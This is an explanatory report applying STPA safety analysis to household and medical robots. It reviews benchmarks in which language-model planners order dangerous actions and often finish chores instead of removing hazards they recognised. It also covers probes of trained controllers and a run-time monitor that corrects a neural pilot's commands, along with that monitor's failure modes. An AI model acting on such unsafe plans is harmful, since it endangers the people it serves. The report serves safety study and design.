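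There are no accident data to settle the question. The researchers acknowledge that the analysis rests on a modelled workflow and expert assumptions. They have tried the prototype on a 50-kilogram mannequin and demonstrated it with a member of the research team. Breast Cancer Now, which funds the project, says safety tests of the interaction between robot and patient are still to come. No independent team appears to have repeated the analysis, and five of its six authors are project members listed in *Mammobot* (Zhu, 2025).

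### A home without a radiographer

Some of the requirements would suit a home robot with little change. If the user tells the medicine robot to stop and later lets it continue, R23 implies that it should check again whether the dose is due and whether the user is awake and upright. The low-level controller could enforce this check even if the planner had already ordered the handover. The MammoBot researchers also recommend several ways to request a stop, at least one of them independent of the user interface, which supports giving the stop order its own route.

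The radiographer is much harder to replace. They review the robot's plan, watch for signs of pain, decide when to continue and can stop the session. They also have legal duties under United Kingdom radiation rules, which make employers, referrers, practitioners and operators each personally and professionally responsible for complying, according to *Guidance for the implementation of the IRMER regulations 2017*. A radiographer can hold one or more of these roles. A user who lives alone has no trained person with comparable duties beside them.

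If a home robot had the same division of work, its user would have to do the radiographer's job as well as the patient's. Many of the radiographer's 23 UCAs would become the user's, and the user might be tired, in pain or unable to see the robot's screen. Requirements that depend on two people would also be much less useful. For example, R24 requires the patient's agreement and the radiographer's confirmation, but at home both answers might come from the same person, who could make the same mistake twice. A remote operator or a relative could give the second answer, as long as they received enough feedback to judge the situation themselves.

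A patient meets MammoBot about once every three years, so the researchers worry about anxiety and unfamiliar instructions. Someone who uses a home robot every day will know its routines but may stop checking what it does. The home user could then over-trust the robot, a problem the researchers mostly attribute to the radiographer in MammoBot's case.

The requirements for physical support depend most heavily on having staff nearby. One revised requirement allows the arms to assist only after the patient's posture has been stable for a minimum time. In the hospital, the radiographer and carer can keep the patient steady at the start. A person alone at home who needed the robot to sit upright might never meet the condition.

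R25 raises a similar problem. It makes the arms less rigid after a fault or interruption, but the SHARD analysis gives a high rating to removing support from a patient who still relies on it. In the hospital scenario, the support team takes over within a few seconds. At home, help could be an hour away, so a robot bearing someone's weight would have to keep holding them or lower them safely onto a seat.

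## Language-model planners tested on dangerous household tasks

The dressing robot and MammoBot follow fixed sequences, so their analyses can't show how often a language model would order something dangerous. Three benchmarks from 2026, each a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score different models, give some evidence. The model receives a task and a description or image of the scene, and returns a judgement, an action or a whole plan, but no physical robot carries it out.

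### Judging the request and judging the plan

One way to test a planner is to give it a dangerous request and see whether it refuses. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) includes such tasks and reports that even the best agents of the time struggled to reject them. But a request to put down a knife when a child is nearby is harmless unless the plan makes it dangerous, so Zhang and colleagues judge the planned actions instead. In STPA terms, they examine the planner's commands rather than the user's.

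The DESPITE benchmark has 12,279 tasks, not all of them set in homes. The researchers drew on collections of household chores, a database of social norms and injury records from US emergency departments. A language model turned this material into planning tasks, and human reviewers rejected about a third of those that had passed automatic checks. The dangers are physical, such as burns and collisions, or social, such as breaches of privacy.

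A program checks whether a plan is dangerous. Some actions have a danger condition c and a danger value δ. A counter d starts at zero and rises by δ whenever the plan includes such an action while c is true. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and d is still zero at the end. In the knife example, the action is PLACE_ON(knife, table) and c is child_near(table).

This rule has the same form as an unsafe control action (UCA) of the second type, because it pairs a command with the context that makes it dangerous. The model's input shows that a child is near the table but doesn't include the rule. The program gives the same verdict every time, which a language model acting as judge may not. People still had to decide which rules were sensible, and they disagreed with the generated tasks most often on social norms.

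### Whether better planners are safer

Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. The table shows results for six of the models. The last column gives what the researchers call "safety intention", which is how often a model avoided danger, ignoring mistakes that would have made its plan unworkable. They use it to measure awareness of danger separately from planning skill.

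| Model | No workable plan | Workable but dangerous | Workable and safe | Safety intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 0.5% | 18.5% | 81.0% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.4% | 28.3% | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp Thinking | 0.7% | 43.0% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% | 48.2% | 44.8% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.5% | 30.9% | 21.6% | 52.0% |
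| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 41.4% |

The smallest model produced the fewest dangerous plans because it produced hardly any workable ones. Llama 3.1 405B, which has more than 100 times as many parameters, completed far more tasks safely but also produced far more workable plans that would cause harm.

Across the 18 open-source models, a tenfold increase in size added 26.8 percentage points to the share of workable plans, 12.0 points to the share that were also safe, and only 4.5 points to safety intention. The larger models were safer mainly because more of their plans worked. Similarly, *SafeAgentBench* had earlier found that a better language model improved planning but barely changed awareness of danger.

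Three proprietary models that reason at length before answering did better, with safety intention between 71% and 81%. Reasoning alone doesn't explain their higher scores, since DeepSeek's reasoning model planned almost perfectly but scored only 56.9%. Zhang and colleagues couldn't identify the cause because the proprietary models' makers publish too little about their training.

The researchers summarise their results as S ≈ F × SI, where S is the share of safe, workable plans, F the share of workable plans and SI safety intention. The formula fits the 23 models closely, but part of the fit is automatic. When nearly every plan works, S and SI measure almost the same thing, and when almost none works, S must be close to zero. In between, the formula overestimates S. For Qwen3 Coder 480B it predicts 0.532 × 0.472, or 25%, but only 16.8% of the model's plans were safe and workable. One likely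 reason is that the safe plan usually needs an extra step, which gives a weak planner another chance to make a mistake.

These rates don't describe ordinary chores, because the researchers chose the 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven models had found hard. Zhang and colleagues argue that robots in use would fail at least as often, since they must also interpret camera images. That is plausible for the same tasks, but a typical day in a home would include easier ones. Clutter in the home could raise the failure rate. When the researchers added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, the share of plans that were both safe and workable fell by an average of 18.6 points. GPT-5 mini still produced workable plans almost every time, but the share of its plans that were safe fell by 22.9 points.

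### Recognising a hazard and dealing with it

A planner may leave a knife near a child because it does not recognise the danger, or despite recognising it. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured recognition and action separately. It tested eleven models that can interpret images, using 30 simulated kitchens and six kinds of hazard. One copy of each model judged whether the scene contained a hazard. Another copy chose the next action in a chore, such as washing a knife, and was instructed to deal with every hazard before continuing.

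The table compares the strongest model with one of the best open models. Both received a written description of the scene as well as the image.

| Hazard | Gemini 2.5 Pro: recognised | Gemini 2.5 Pro: corrected | Qwen 3 VL 32B: recognised | Qwen 3 VL 32B: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire: a stove burner is on | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 71.2% |
| Appliance misuse: a metal or flammable object is in the microwave | 100% | 92.9% | 75.7% | 0.7% |
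| Spoilage: the refrigerator is open | 100% | 91.7% | 9.5% | 15.1% |
| Property damage: a phone, book or paper towel roll is in the sink | 85.7% | 35.7% | 60.4% | 1.9% |
| Unsanitary: an object needed for the chore is on a dirty floor | 92.9% | 28.6% | 82.4% | 24.3% |
| Fall or trip: a cabinet is open | 76.5% | 11.8% | 16.0% | 4.7% |
| Average | 92.5% | 60.1% | 57.2% | 19.7% |

Qwen recognised three-quarters of the dangerous objects in microwaves but removed almost none. When no hazard was present, it planned reasonably well, choosing the expected action about 81% of the time when it had to handle something. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues conclude that models prioritise finishing the chore over removing the danger.

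The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The judge's question draws attention to hazards, and models often answered yes when there was none. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a hazard in 87.1% of the scenes where the researchers had not added one. Some correct actions may also have been scored as failures because the scoring, as described, requires a model to label its action "Remove Hazard" as well as choose the right one. To save money, the researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on only 100 examples, so its percentage for any single hazard is based on a handful of cases.

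But the test also made planning easier by giving each model the correct history of actions at every step, so a planner never had to recover from its own earlier mistakes. The researchers expect the gap to widen in real homes.

When the copy of Qwen doing the chore also received the judge's answer, it removed 71.1% of the dangerous objects from microwaves, up from 0.7%, and its average rose from 19.7% to 32.5%. But the share of burners it turned off fell from 71.2% to 43.7%. In a control structure, the judge's answer would be an extra feedback arrow to the planner. A designer who added such a judge would have to retest the hazards that the planner already handled well.

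### Single actions and whole plans

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models judge a single action with how they plan a whole chore. Nine models were given 1,000 single actions to judge, half of them unsafe, such as wiping a hot stove burner. The planning test used 243 longer tasks, such as making coffee or boiling a potato, in scenes with an average of 12 possible hazards among 96 objects. A text-based simulator checked for danger before each step and again at the end.

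The middle columns below show how often each model judged single actions correctly. The last two columns show the share of longer tasks it completed without any hazard. For the first of these two columns, the model received examples of ordinary plans. For the second, it also received examples of safe plans, written safety guidelines and a chance to review its own plan.

| Model | Unsafe actions identified | Safe actions accepted | Safe, completed tasks: no safety help | Safe, completed tasks: all safety help |
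|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 77.3% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 78.6% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 84.0% | 25.1% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 91.8% | 93.4% | 15.6% | 30.6% |

Farag and colleagues conclude that models can recognise unsafe actions in isolation but struggle to stay safe over long plans. Simpler explanations account for some of the drop. Qwen3 32B reached the goal in only about half the tasks, so many of its failures were due to not completing the chore. A long plan also offers more chances to go wrong, with an average of five of the 12 hazards able to occur while it ran. If Qwen3 32B caught each of those five independently at its single-action rate of 91.8%, it would catch all five in 0.918⁵, or 65%, of plans. Even with all the safety help, about 51% of its plans were free of hazards.

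Farag and colleagues' count of individual hazards is better evidence. Given all the safety help, models failed to mitigate 57% of the hazards they encountered. They corrected 32%, for instance by washing a dirty plate, and avoided 11% by choosing a safer object. Plan length alone does not easily explain these results.

The help made a large difference to the stronger models. Gemini 3 Pro more than doubled its share of safe, completed tasks, so it could evidently identify dangers that its plans had not accounted for when safety wasn't mentioned. But the guidelines summarised the hazards in the benchmark. Designers of a home robot would need a hazard analysis to write similar guidelines, because they would first have to know which hazards to expect. The review also cut the share of tasks that GPT-5 mini completed, safely or not, from 79.8% to 60.9%.

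### Which types of unsafe command the planners gave

None of the three benchmarks uses STPA's types of unsafe control action, so assigning their failures to those types requires interpretation. Most fit the second type, in which the planner gives a command that is dangerous in its context. When models in the study by Torres-Fonseca and colleagues failed to remove a dangerous object from the microwave, 55% of their wrong actions were to close the microwave or turn it on. When they left a phone or book in the sink, 39% of their wrong actions were to turn on the tap. *CAPSafe* lists 41 causes of hazards, and 35 of them pair a command with a dangerous context, such as putting food on a dirty dish.

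The other six causes in *CAPSafe* concern things left on or open. They correspond to the first type, a needed command that the planner doesn't give. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest planner, made this mistake most. Hazards it left behind accounted for 62% of its unsafe tasks. For example, it might cook the potato safely but leave the burner on. On average, however, 67% of unsafe tasks had hazards only during the work, 19% only afterwards and 14% at both times.

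Many failures belong to both types, so exact totals for each would mean little. A planner that turns on the tap while a phone is in the sink has given a dangerous command and failed to order the phone's removal. An STPA would list both UCAs, since a designer could prevent the damage either by keeping the tap off or by making the planner clear the sink first.

The third type covers commands that come too early, too late or in the wrong order. The benchmarks test order fairly well. In two examples from Zhang and colleagues, a kitchen robot adds salt before checking how salty the dish is, and a delivery robot interrupts a church service instead of waiting. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes a related benchmark, IS-Bench, that checks safety conditions immediately before an action. For example, a robot must not wipe a sink until the electric blender in it has been removed. *SafeRelBench* (2026) reports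 that the main difficulty in its household tasks is deciding when an action becomes safe, more than spotting the hazard.

The three main benchmarks leave out clock time, which is different from the order of actions. *SPOC* (2026) comes closer to including it, because a planner must turn off appliances that pose a fire risk within a set number of steps. But a step has no fixed duration, since closing a drawer might take two seconds and crossing the house a minute.

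*RT-Safe* (2026) lets time pass while a model computes its next action. Its simulated city has moving pedestrians and vehicles, so an action that was safe when the model received its observation may be unsafe by the time the model outputs it. Eight models completed most of their navigation tasks, but in the hardest setting only 0.7% of attempts ended without a safety event. That rate can't be applied to a living room, which has no traffic, but the delay would still matter there. If the user stands up while the planner is still choosing where to send the robot, the command may be based on an image of an empty floor.

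None of the three tests covers the fourth type, a command that stops too soon or goes on too long. The way Zhang and colleagues represent tasks can't express continuous change. In *CAPSafe*, a burner is hot as soon as the planner turns it on and at room temperature as soon as the planner turns it off. A plan that turns off the burner and wipes it in the next step is therefore safe in the simulator, but in a real kitchen it would put a cloth on hot metal.

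This omission matters less for planners, whose commands are usually single messages, than for the low-level controller, which none of the three benchmarks includes.

### Missing feedback, wrong beliefs and bad decisions

In STPA's fourth step, analysts ask whether an unsafe command came from missing feedback, a wrong process model or a poor decision based on correct information. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues sorted 162 failures by hand into categories that partly separate these causes. The right-hand column gives the equivalent STPA terms.

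| What happened | Failures | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| The judge recognised the hazard, but the planner did not deal with it | 55 | A poor decision, or a process model that left out the hazard |
| Neither copy of the model recognised the hazard | 43 | Wrong process model, usually from an image alone |
| The model reported a hazard that was absent or irrelevant | 42 | Wrong process model |
| The model noticed the object but not why it was dangerous | 11 | Wrong process model of how the appliance behaves |
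| The model lost track of which steps it had completed | 7 | Wrong process model |
| The model gave its answer in the wrong form | 4 | A command that the robot could not carry out |

By this count, about two-thirds of the failures involve a wrong process model. The researchers don't describe the 162 as a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for all failures.

The top row is the hardest to interpret. The model identified the hazard when asked, but a different copy of it made the decision, and that copy often didn't mention the hazard when it described the scene. In one case, the judge reported a phone in the sink, while the planner stated that there were no hazards and turned on the tap. The planner's process model may have included the phone, which would make this a poor decision from correct information, or it may have lacked the phone. The large improvement with objects in microwaves,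 once the planner received the judge's answer, fits the second explanation better. Researchers would have to examine the model's internals to be sure.

Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 33.1% of hazards when it had only images and 60.1% when it also had a written description. The images usually showed the hazard, so the model had received the feedback but misread it. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) found similar weaknesses in models that watch a household robot for unsafe actions. These models often missed important objects and were poor at judging when things happened.

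Planners are tested much less on feedback that is missing altogether. Zhang et al. and Farag et al. describe the scene in full, so a planner that errs in their tests usually had the facts it needed. The salt example is an exception, because the planner has to order a check to get the information. The medicine robot's second dose is a harder case, because no description of the kitchen could include the unrecorded first dose.

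### Using a list of UCAs to write the tests

A benchmark measures how often mistakes occur, which STPA doesn't. It can show that one model leaves the burner on more often than another, or that new instructions prevent one mistake but cause a different one. Unlike STPA, *CAPSafe* also ranks its hazards by severity. Two language models scored the hazards, and three people agreed with the ranking in 28 of 30 comparisons. But the ranking doesn't account for who lives in the home. It rates soap on the floor as moderate and an open drawer as low, though either could cause a serious fall for someone who is unsteady and sees poorly.

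STPA offers a reasoned way to choose what to test. The six hazards in *SafetyALFRED* come from common kitchen accidents, and the 41 causes in *CAPSafe* come from earlier research, brainstorming and suggestions from language models. None of these 47 hazards and causes depends on what a person in the room is doing. A planner could therefore score perfectly on both benchmarks and still order a handover to someone who is asleep, or continue a task after the user has withdrawn the request. An analyst who goes through the planner's commands one by one is more likely to think of these cases, but may still miss them.

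A team could write a pair of tests in Zhang and colleagues' format for each of the planner's unsafe control actions. For the second dose, the action would be HAND_OVER(box, user) and the danger condition would be dose_taken_today(user). One test would include the earlier dose in the task description to check whether the planner uses that information. The other would leave it out but offer an action such as ASK(daughter) to check whether the planner looks for the missing information.

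Even then, the result would be a rate per dangerous situation, not a rate per year. Suppose the user asks for medicine twice a day, has already taken the dose one time in a hundred, and the planner orders the handover in three out of ten such cases. The expected number of second doses is 730 × 0.01 × 0.3, or about two a year. A benchmark can estimate only the 0.3, and the manufacturer would have to observe real homes to find the other two numbers.

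The rates also go out of date quickly. The proprietary models that *CAPSafe* tested date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. A manufacturer would need to repeat the tests with the model in its own robot, and again after each update.

Tests in text or simulation leave out much of what happens after the planner gives a command. They can't show whether the gripper holds the box, whether the camera detects a foot in front of the wheels, or whether the user notices a mistake in time to say stop. To find out, researchers would have to test the planner, the low-level controller and the user together.

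## Controllers that are trained rather than programmed

Benchmarks can show how often a planner orders something dangerous, but designers also need to know why it does so to prevent it. In STPA's fourth step, analysts look for the cause in the controller's process model and in its control algorithm, the rule it uses to choose a command. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), many loss scenarios arise from flaws in one or the other.

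In a programmed controller, an engineer can look up both the process model and the control algorithm. Thomas (2023) traces the Mars Polar Lander's early engine shutdown to a process model that wrongly changed to "on the ground". An engineer can find the variable that stores this value and the rule that uses it. A neural network has no equivalent lines of code. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the outputs are good enough, and nobody specifies what each setting represents.

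This problem can affect two controllers in a home robot. The planner is a trained language model, and the low-level controller may be a trained network too. Figure's System 0, for example, replaced more than 100,000 lines of code that an engineer could have read.

### Two explanations for the same command

In UCA 3, the medicine robot's planner orders a pick-up although several boxes match the request and the user has not chosen one. At least two loss scenarios would fit:

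- *The planner's process model contains only one matching box, because the planner has misread the camera image. It orders the pick-up without asking.*
- *The planner's process model contains all three boxes, but training has made it more likely to finish a task than to ask a question. It orders the robot to pick up the nearest box.*

The first scenario calls for a better description of the shelf, and the second for a rule that makes the planner ask. In a conventional program, an engineer could check whether the stored number of boxes was one or three, but a language model's settings don't include a labelled box count.

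The *STPA Handbook* lists three ways a control algorithm can be flawed: the program does not follow its specification, the specification is wrong, or the algorithm becomes inadequate as conditions change. Only the third applies directly to a trained network. For instance, a pharmacy might change its packaging and the planner might begin to confuse the boxes. The handbook marks one of its example scenarios as unfinished because the scenario doesn't explain why a touchdown signal is missing. Many scenarios for a trained controller would remain unfinished in the same way.

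STPA already covers people, whose thoughts analysts can't read either. The handbook treats a person's decision-making as a control algorithm that training, procedures and experience may shape. But analysts can interview a pilot, and they know from their own experience how people misread a dial. They can't question a network that drives motors, and although they can question a language model, its answer is a new output that may not describe how it produced the earlier command.

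To help distinguish the two scenarios, an experimenter can add a sentence to the planner's input stating that three boxes match. If the planner then asks the user to choose, the first scenario becomes more likely. If it still orders a pick-up without asking, the second becomes more likely. The result is not conclusive, because the added sentence might itself prompt the planner to ask.

### Reading a network's internal state

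Researchers can recover part of a process model with a probe, a simple program trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) did this for OpenVLA, a network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the probes identified the states of objects and actions with accuracy above 0.90 in most layers. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses probes to estimate how far a robot has got with a task, and detects a failure when progress departs from that of a successful run.

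However, a fact that researchers can read from a network may have no influence on what the robot does. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examines this by taking the recorded inputs from a successful run, replacing the object named in the instruction, and comparing the movements that successive layers of the network would produce. For the medicine robot, a probe might show that the planner has registered three boxes, but not whether that number affects its choice. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) notes that there has been relatively little work of this kind on robots.

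In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with trained parts. Only two modelled the development of the system as well as its operation, and none looked inside the network. Qi and colleagues argue that such analyses miss causes in the data, the network's design and its training. Their extended method, DeepSTPA, adds the developers and the network's layers to the control structure.

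DeepSTPA has been tried on a car's automatic brake controlled by a trained network. The new unsafe control actions (UCAs) include a developer writing an incomplete reward function, the formula that scores the network's behaviour in training, and a network layer extracting too little information from its input because of its settings. The first gives an analyst a person and a decision to examine. The second is a design flaw rather than a command, so it belongs in a loss scenario.

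Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA "comprehensive" and ordinary STPA "partial" at finding hazards, but they don't count the hazards each found. They also rate DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult. A robot maker that buys its language model from another company may not know how that company trained it, which would make DeepSTPA even more difficult.

### RL-STPA and the simulated drone

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, replace part of the fourth step with experiments. Their method is for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions, receives a reward after each, and gradually changes to earn more. They keep STPA's first step but reinterpret the others:

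| Step | Ordinary STPA | RL-STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Define losses, hazards and constraints | The same |
| Structure | Draw the controllers, commands and feedback | Divide the task into phases and test the trained network on each |
| UCAs | Examine each command | Examine what the network does in each phase |
| Loss scenarios | Work out why each UCA could occur | Disturb the simulation and record when the network fails |
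| Requirements | Write constraints on design and behaviour | Set operating limits, change the training and repeat the analysis |

Dividing the task into phases makes the analysis manageable, because there are too many combinations of sensor reading and motor command to examine them all. Analysts choose the phases by their order in time, by similarities in the network's internal activity, or by expert judgement. The network still learns the whole task at once, because training it on each phase separately could remove behaviour that emerges only when the phases are combined.

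Analysts search for loss scenarios by varying the disturbances over a grid. The proposed disturbances include blocking up to half of a sensor's field of view, delaying its data by up to five frames, making the motors respond late, and adding wind or fog. The analysts then look for conditions associated with failure.

The case study is a simulated drone that delivers a package through a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. The researchers trained its network for 20 million time steps and divided the flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They report results only for obstacle avoidance, in which the drone must get past an obstacle to reach a target on the other side.

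The analysis identified four unsafe control actions (UCAs), one for each of STPA's types. The network may fail to avoid an obstacle, swerve when there is none, react too late, or react too weakly. The analysis puts the last under "stopped too soon, applied too long", although the *STPA Handbook* classes a command of the wrong size as the second type, in which providing the control action leads to a hazard.

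| Obstacle | Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | None | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees | None | 90% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to reactions of the wrong strength. In medium wind, the network reacted too weakly in some cases and too strongly in others. This doesn't establish whether the network misjudged the distance, the wind or the drone's own momentum. They acknowledge that they can correlate conditions with failures but still have a limited causal understanding of the network's decisions.

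The most useful result is in the first row. The drone got past the tree every time in still air, but it came within 0.25 metres of it, which the researchers had defined as a hazard. A standard test that counted only successful flights would not have shown this. They measured it with a separate penalty of −5 × (0.25 − d)/0.25, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres. The penalty is −1 at 0.20 metres and −5 at contact.

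Despite this, Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the network is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own constraint on distance. The still-air result also comes from only 20 runs, and a drone that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20. The researchers added windy conditions to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but they don't report whether either helped.

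Successful tasks could hide hazards in a home robot in the same way, though this is an inference from the drone and the researchers did not test it. The medicine robot might deliver the box in every one of 20 trials but press too hard on the user's hand in several. Its designers should therefore record contact force separately from successful deliveries, and vary conditions such as the user's grip and how quickly they reach for the box.

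The method would be harder to apply to the planner. Wind speed can be varied from 0 to 18 m/s, but the ways a person can ask for medicine and the events earlier that day have no such scale. A grid search also covers only what the analysts decide to vary. If they didn't think of the daughter's visit, the simulations would not show that the planner orders a second dose after it. Replacing the control structure with phases makes such an omission more likely, because the daughter, the user and their feedback no longer appear on a diagram.

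### A neural pilot and its safety monitor

Designers can also put a conventional program between the network and the machine to correct dangerous commands, whatever their cause. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) applied STPA to such an arrangement in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*. They analyzed a proposed flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation behind another, with a safety pilot on board.

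| Controller | Command | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Desired pitch, roll, speed and yaw | Run-time monitor |
| Run-time monitor | The same command, corrected if necessary | Control selector |
| Envelope monitor | Switch to the safety pilot | Control selector |
| Safety pilot | The pilot's own flying commands | Control selector |
| Safety pilot | A request to take control | Envelope monitor |
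| Control selector | The command from the monitor or the pilot | Aircraft |

The run-time monitor keeps the aircraft away from the leader and inside the permitted airspace. The envelope monitor checks quantities such as speed and roll, and hands control to the pilot if they exceed their limits. The pilot or a test engineer can switch the run-time monitor on or off and change its limits.

The run-time monitor makes the smallest correction that satisfies its constraints, so a safe command passes through unchanged. If u₀ is the network's command, the monitor chooses the permitted command u that minimises ‖u₀ − u‖². Near a limit, fewer commands are permitted. Let h be the distance between the aircraft minus the required minimum. The constraint has the form *rate of change of h* + α(h) ≥ 0, where α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. If α(h) were 0.5h per second, the aircraft could close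 at up to 50 metres a second when h is 100 metres, but at only 5 when h is 10 metres.

Hobbs and colleagues found that the network could send a dangerous command, send no command, or send a command too early or too late. They also list a failure to record data. They give only one cause for a dangerous command from the network, training that did not take the safety constraints into account, but nine for a dangerous command from the run-time monitor. The difference is partly because they focus on the monitor, but it also shows how much easier it is to list causes for a controller whose calculations engineers have specified.

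Several of the monitor's UCAs would not exist without the monitor:

| How the monitor creates a hazard | Proposed protection |
|---|---|
| It receives a wrong position and corrects a command that was safe | Check positions against earlier ones and alert the pilot |
| Someone enters the wrong boundary or minimum distance | Make the units obvious and check the values |
| It takes too long to calculate a correction | Require an answer within part of the time available |
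| Someone switches it back on when the aircraft is already too close, and it can't find a safe command | Warn the crew before they switch it on |
| It steers the aircraft into the leader's jet wash, where the aircraft may lose control | Have the safety pilot watch for this |

The envelope monitor can also take control away from the network needlessly, because noisy readings near a limit can look like a violation. In a flight test, an unnecessary takeover loses data. If the monitor shows the pilot the wrong status, the pilot may not know that they need to fly the aircraft.

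The run-time monitor can work as specified and still not protect against jet wash, because its constraints cover distance and airspace. Hobbs and colleagues explicitly leave jet wash to the pilot. They describe their requirements as early work for a hypothetical test, so the analysis provides no evidence of how well the protections work.

By inference, a monitor on a home robot could also create a danger outside its scope while avoiding another, and there is no safety pilot at home to watch for what it misses. Suppose the monitor stops the base whenever an object appears in the way. A trained low-level controller might have slowed gradually because the user was leaning on the robot, but the monitor overrides it and the user falls. This is UCA 8 with a different controller responsible, so an analyst should give the monitor its own row in the grid.

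### Constraints on outputs

STPA arguably doesn't need a view inside the network when a monitor, a separate program, can measure the context of a constraint. The context in a UCA is the actual state of affairs, so analysts can write the constraint without knowing how the network decides, and the monitor can enforce it.

Force limits are the clearest example. If the wrist sensor measures more force than the limit allows, a monitor can make the arm yield, whether the network misjudged the distance or learned a bad movement. The designers still have to choose a suitable limit and response, but they don't need to explain the network's mistake first. Other constraints for the medicine robot are harder to enforce:

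| Constraint | What the monitor must know | Whether it can know this |
|---|---|---|
| The arm must not press too hard | Contact force | Yes at the gripper, but the wrist sensor does not measure contact at the elbow |
| The gripper must not open until the user can carry the box | How well the hand supports the box | Usually for rigid boxes, if the robot makes small probing movements |
| The planner must cancel when the user withdraws the request | What the user meant | Only by interpreting speech, which may require another trained network |
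| The planner must not order a handover after today's dose | Doses from every source | Not in the present design |

In the last row, a monitor has the same problem as the FMEA's check on the plan, because the command alone doesn't show whether the handover is safe. Inspecting the planner's internal state wouldn't help either, because the planner has no record of the earlier dose.

A monitor that blocked every doubtful handover would also cause missed doses. Suppose the daughter visits twice a week and gives the user the tablet on one of those visits without recording it. Blocking the handover after both visits would prevent one double dose a week and cause one missed dose.

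Monitors that only block commands also can't prevent UCAs of the first type, in which the controller doesn't give a needed command. The flight monitor can replace the network's command with one that turns the aircraft away, because its constraints define a safe path. To supply a missing command, a monitor for a household planner would have to detect that a burner should now be off or that the user is waiting for medicine, which would require much of the planner's own process model.

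An independent measurement can sometimes reduce the need to understand the network's reasoning. For example, a scan of the barcode on the box can detect a misread label even if no one knows why the planner misread it. Without such a measurement, designers have to rely on tests of the planner, and if they do not know how it decides, they have little basis for predicting what it will do in a home that differs from the test conditions.

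## How much work an analysis takes: a factory robot and a household robot

A monitor is one more controller, so adding one to a robot adds commands, UCAs and loss scenarios to the analysis. Whether a manufacturer can finish an STPA of a home robot depends on how quickly this work grows. Analyses of factory robots give some idea of how much work is involved, and Google has published some of the hours its engineers spent on STPA.

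### Two analyses of factory robots

The University of York has published a draft STPA of a generic collaborative robot (cobot), a factory robot designed to work alongside people. It lists seven hazards, 70 UCAs and 179 causal factors, which are possible reasons for a UCA. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Lesage explains the analysis and what the university learned from it.

In the example, an operator hands the cobot a component for processing. The control structure covers the operators, the cobot's controller, the cobot and the manufacturing process. The controller sends the cobot commands such as "grab component". Training a specialised operator also counts as a control action, and failing to provide it is one of the UCAs. The operator may then misread the cobot's signals and stand in a dangerous area. A possible cause of the missing training is that nobody noticed the operator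 needed it, perhaps because the operator was new or had just changed jobs.

The command to grab a component shows how one control action produces several UCAs:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The cobot does not grab a component that the operator is holding out | The production line stalls |
| Given | The cobot grabs the component at high speed | The cobot comes too close to the operator |
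| Wrong time | The cobot grabs the component before the operator has let go | The operator is in a dangerous area |

Lesage's example of the fourth type, which concerns duration, uses a different command. In it, the cobot releases a component before it is secure. He gives three causes. The component may be too heavy, slippery or the wrong shape to hold, the cobot's settings may not include a check that the component is secure, or the settings may be meant for a different kind of component. However, the causes' reference numbers show that they belong to the grab command. An analyst can easily make such a slip when matching 179 causes to 70 UCAs.

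The cobot analysis has about 2.6 causes for each UCA. At the same rate, the 32 filled cells in the medicine robot's grid would have about 82 causes. Lesage warns that writing and reviewing a UCA for every combination makes the number of actions and causes grow very rapidly, and that analysts have no criterion for knowing when the list is complete. An analyst can split a large control structure into smaller ones, but may then miss dangers that arise between them.

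*An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application* (Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues, 2021) kept the work manageable by analysing a single controller, which drives and steers the robot's mobile base. The base carries a heavy-duty arm and has three modes. It drives itself between tasks, stands still while the operator guides the arm to pick something up, and follows the operator sideways while they drill into concrete.

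The controller has five commands: forward, backward, stop, steer in any direction and steer sideways. Its process model has six items, such as whether the operator is close and whether the position signal is correct. Five items have two values and one has three, so there are 2⁵ × 3 = 96 combinations. A table covering every combination for each command, both given and not given, would have 960 rows. The published table has 33 rows and omits the backward command.

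Even this selection of rows revealed hazards. While drilling, the operator stands between the robot and the concrete with their back to the base. If the controller allowed steering in any direction instead of only sideways, the base could creep towards them unnoticed. The table also showed that a safety stop can hide other problems. A stationary base looks the same whether or not its position signal is correct, so a wrong signal may become apparent only when the stop ends and the base moves. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore want the robot to show clearly which mode it is in and whether the safety stop is active.

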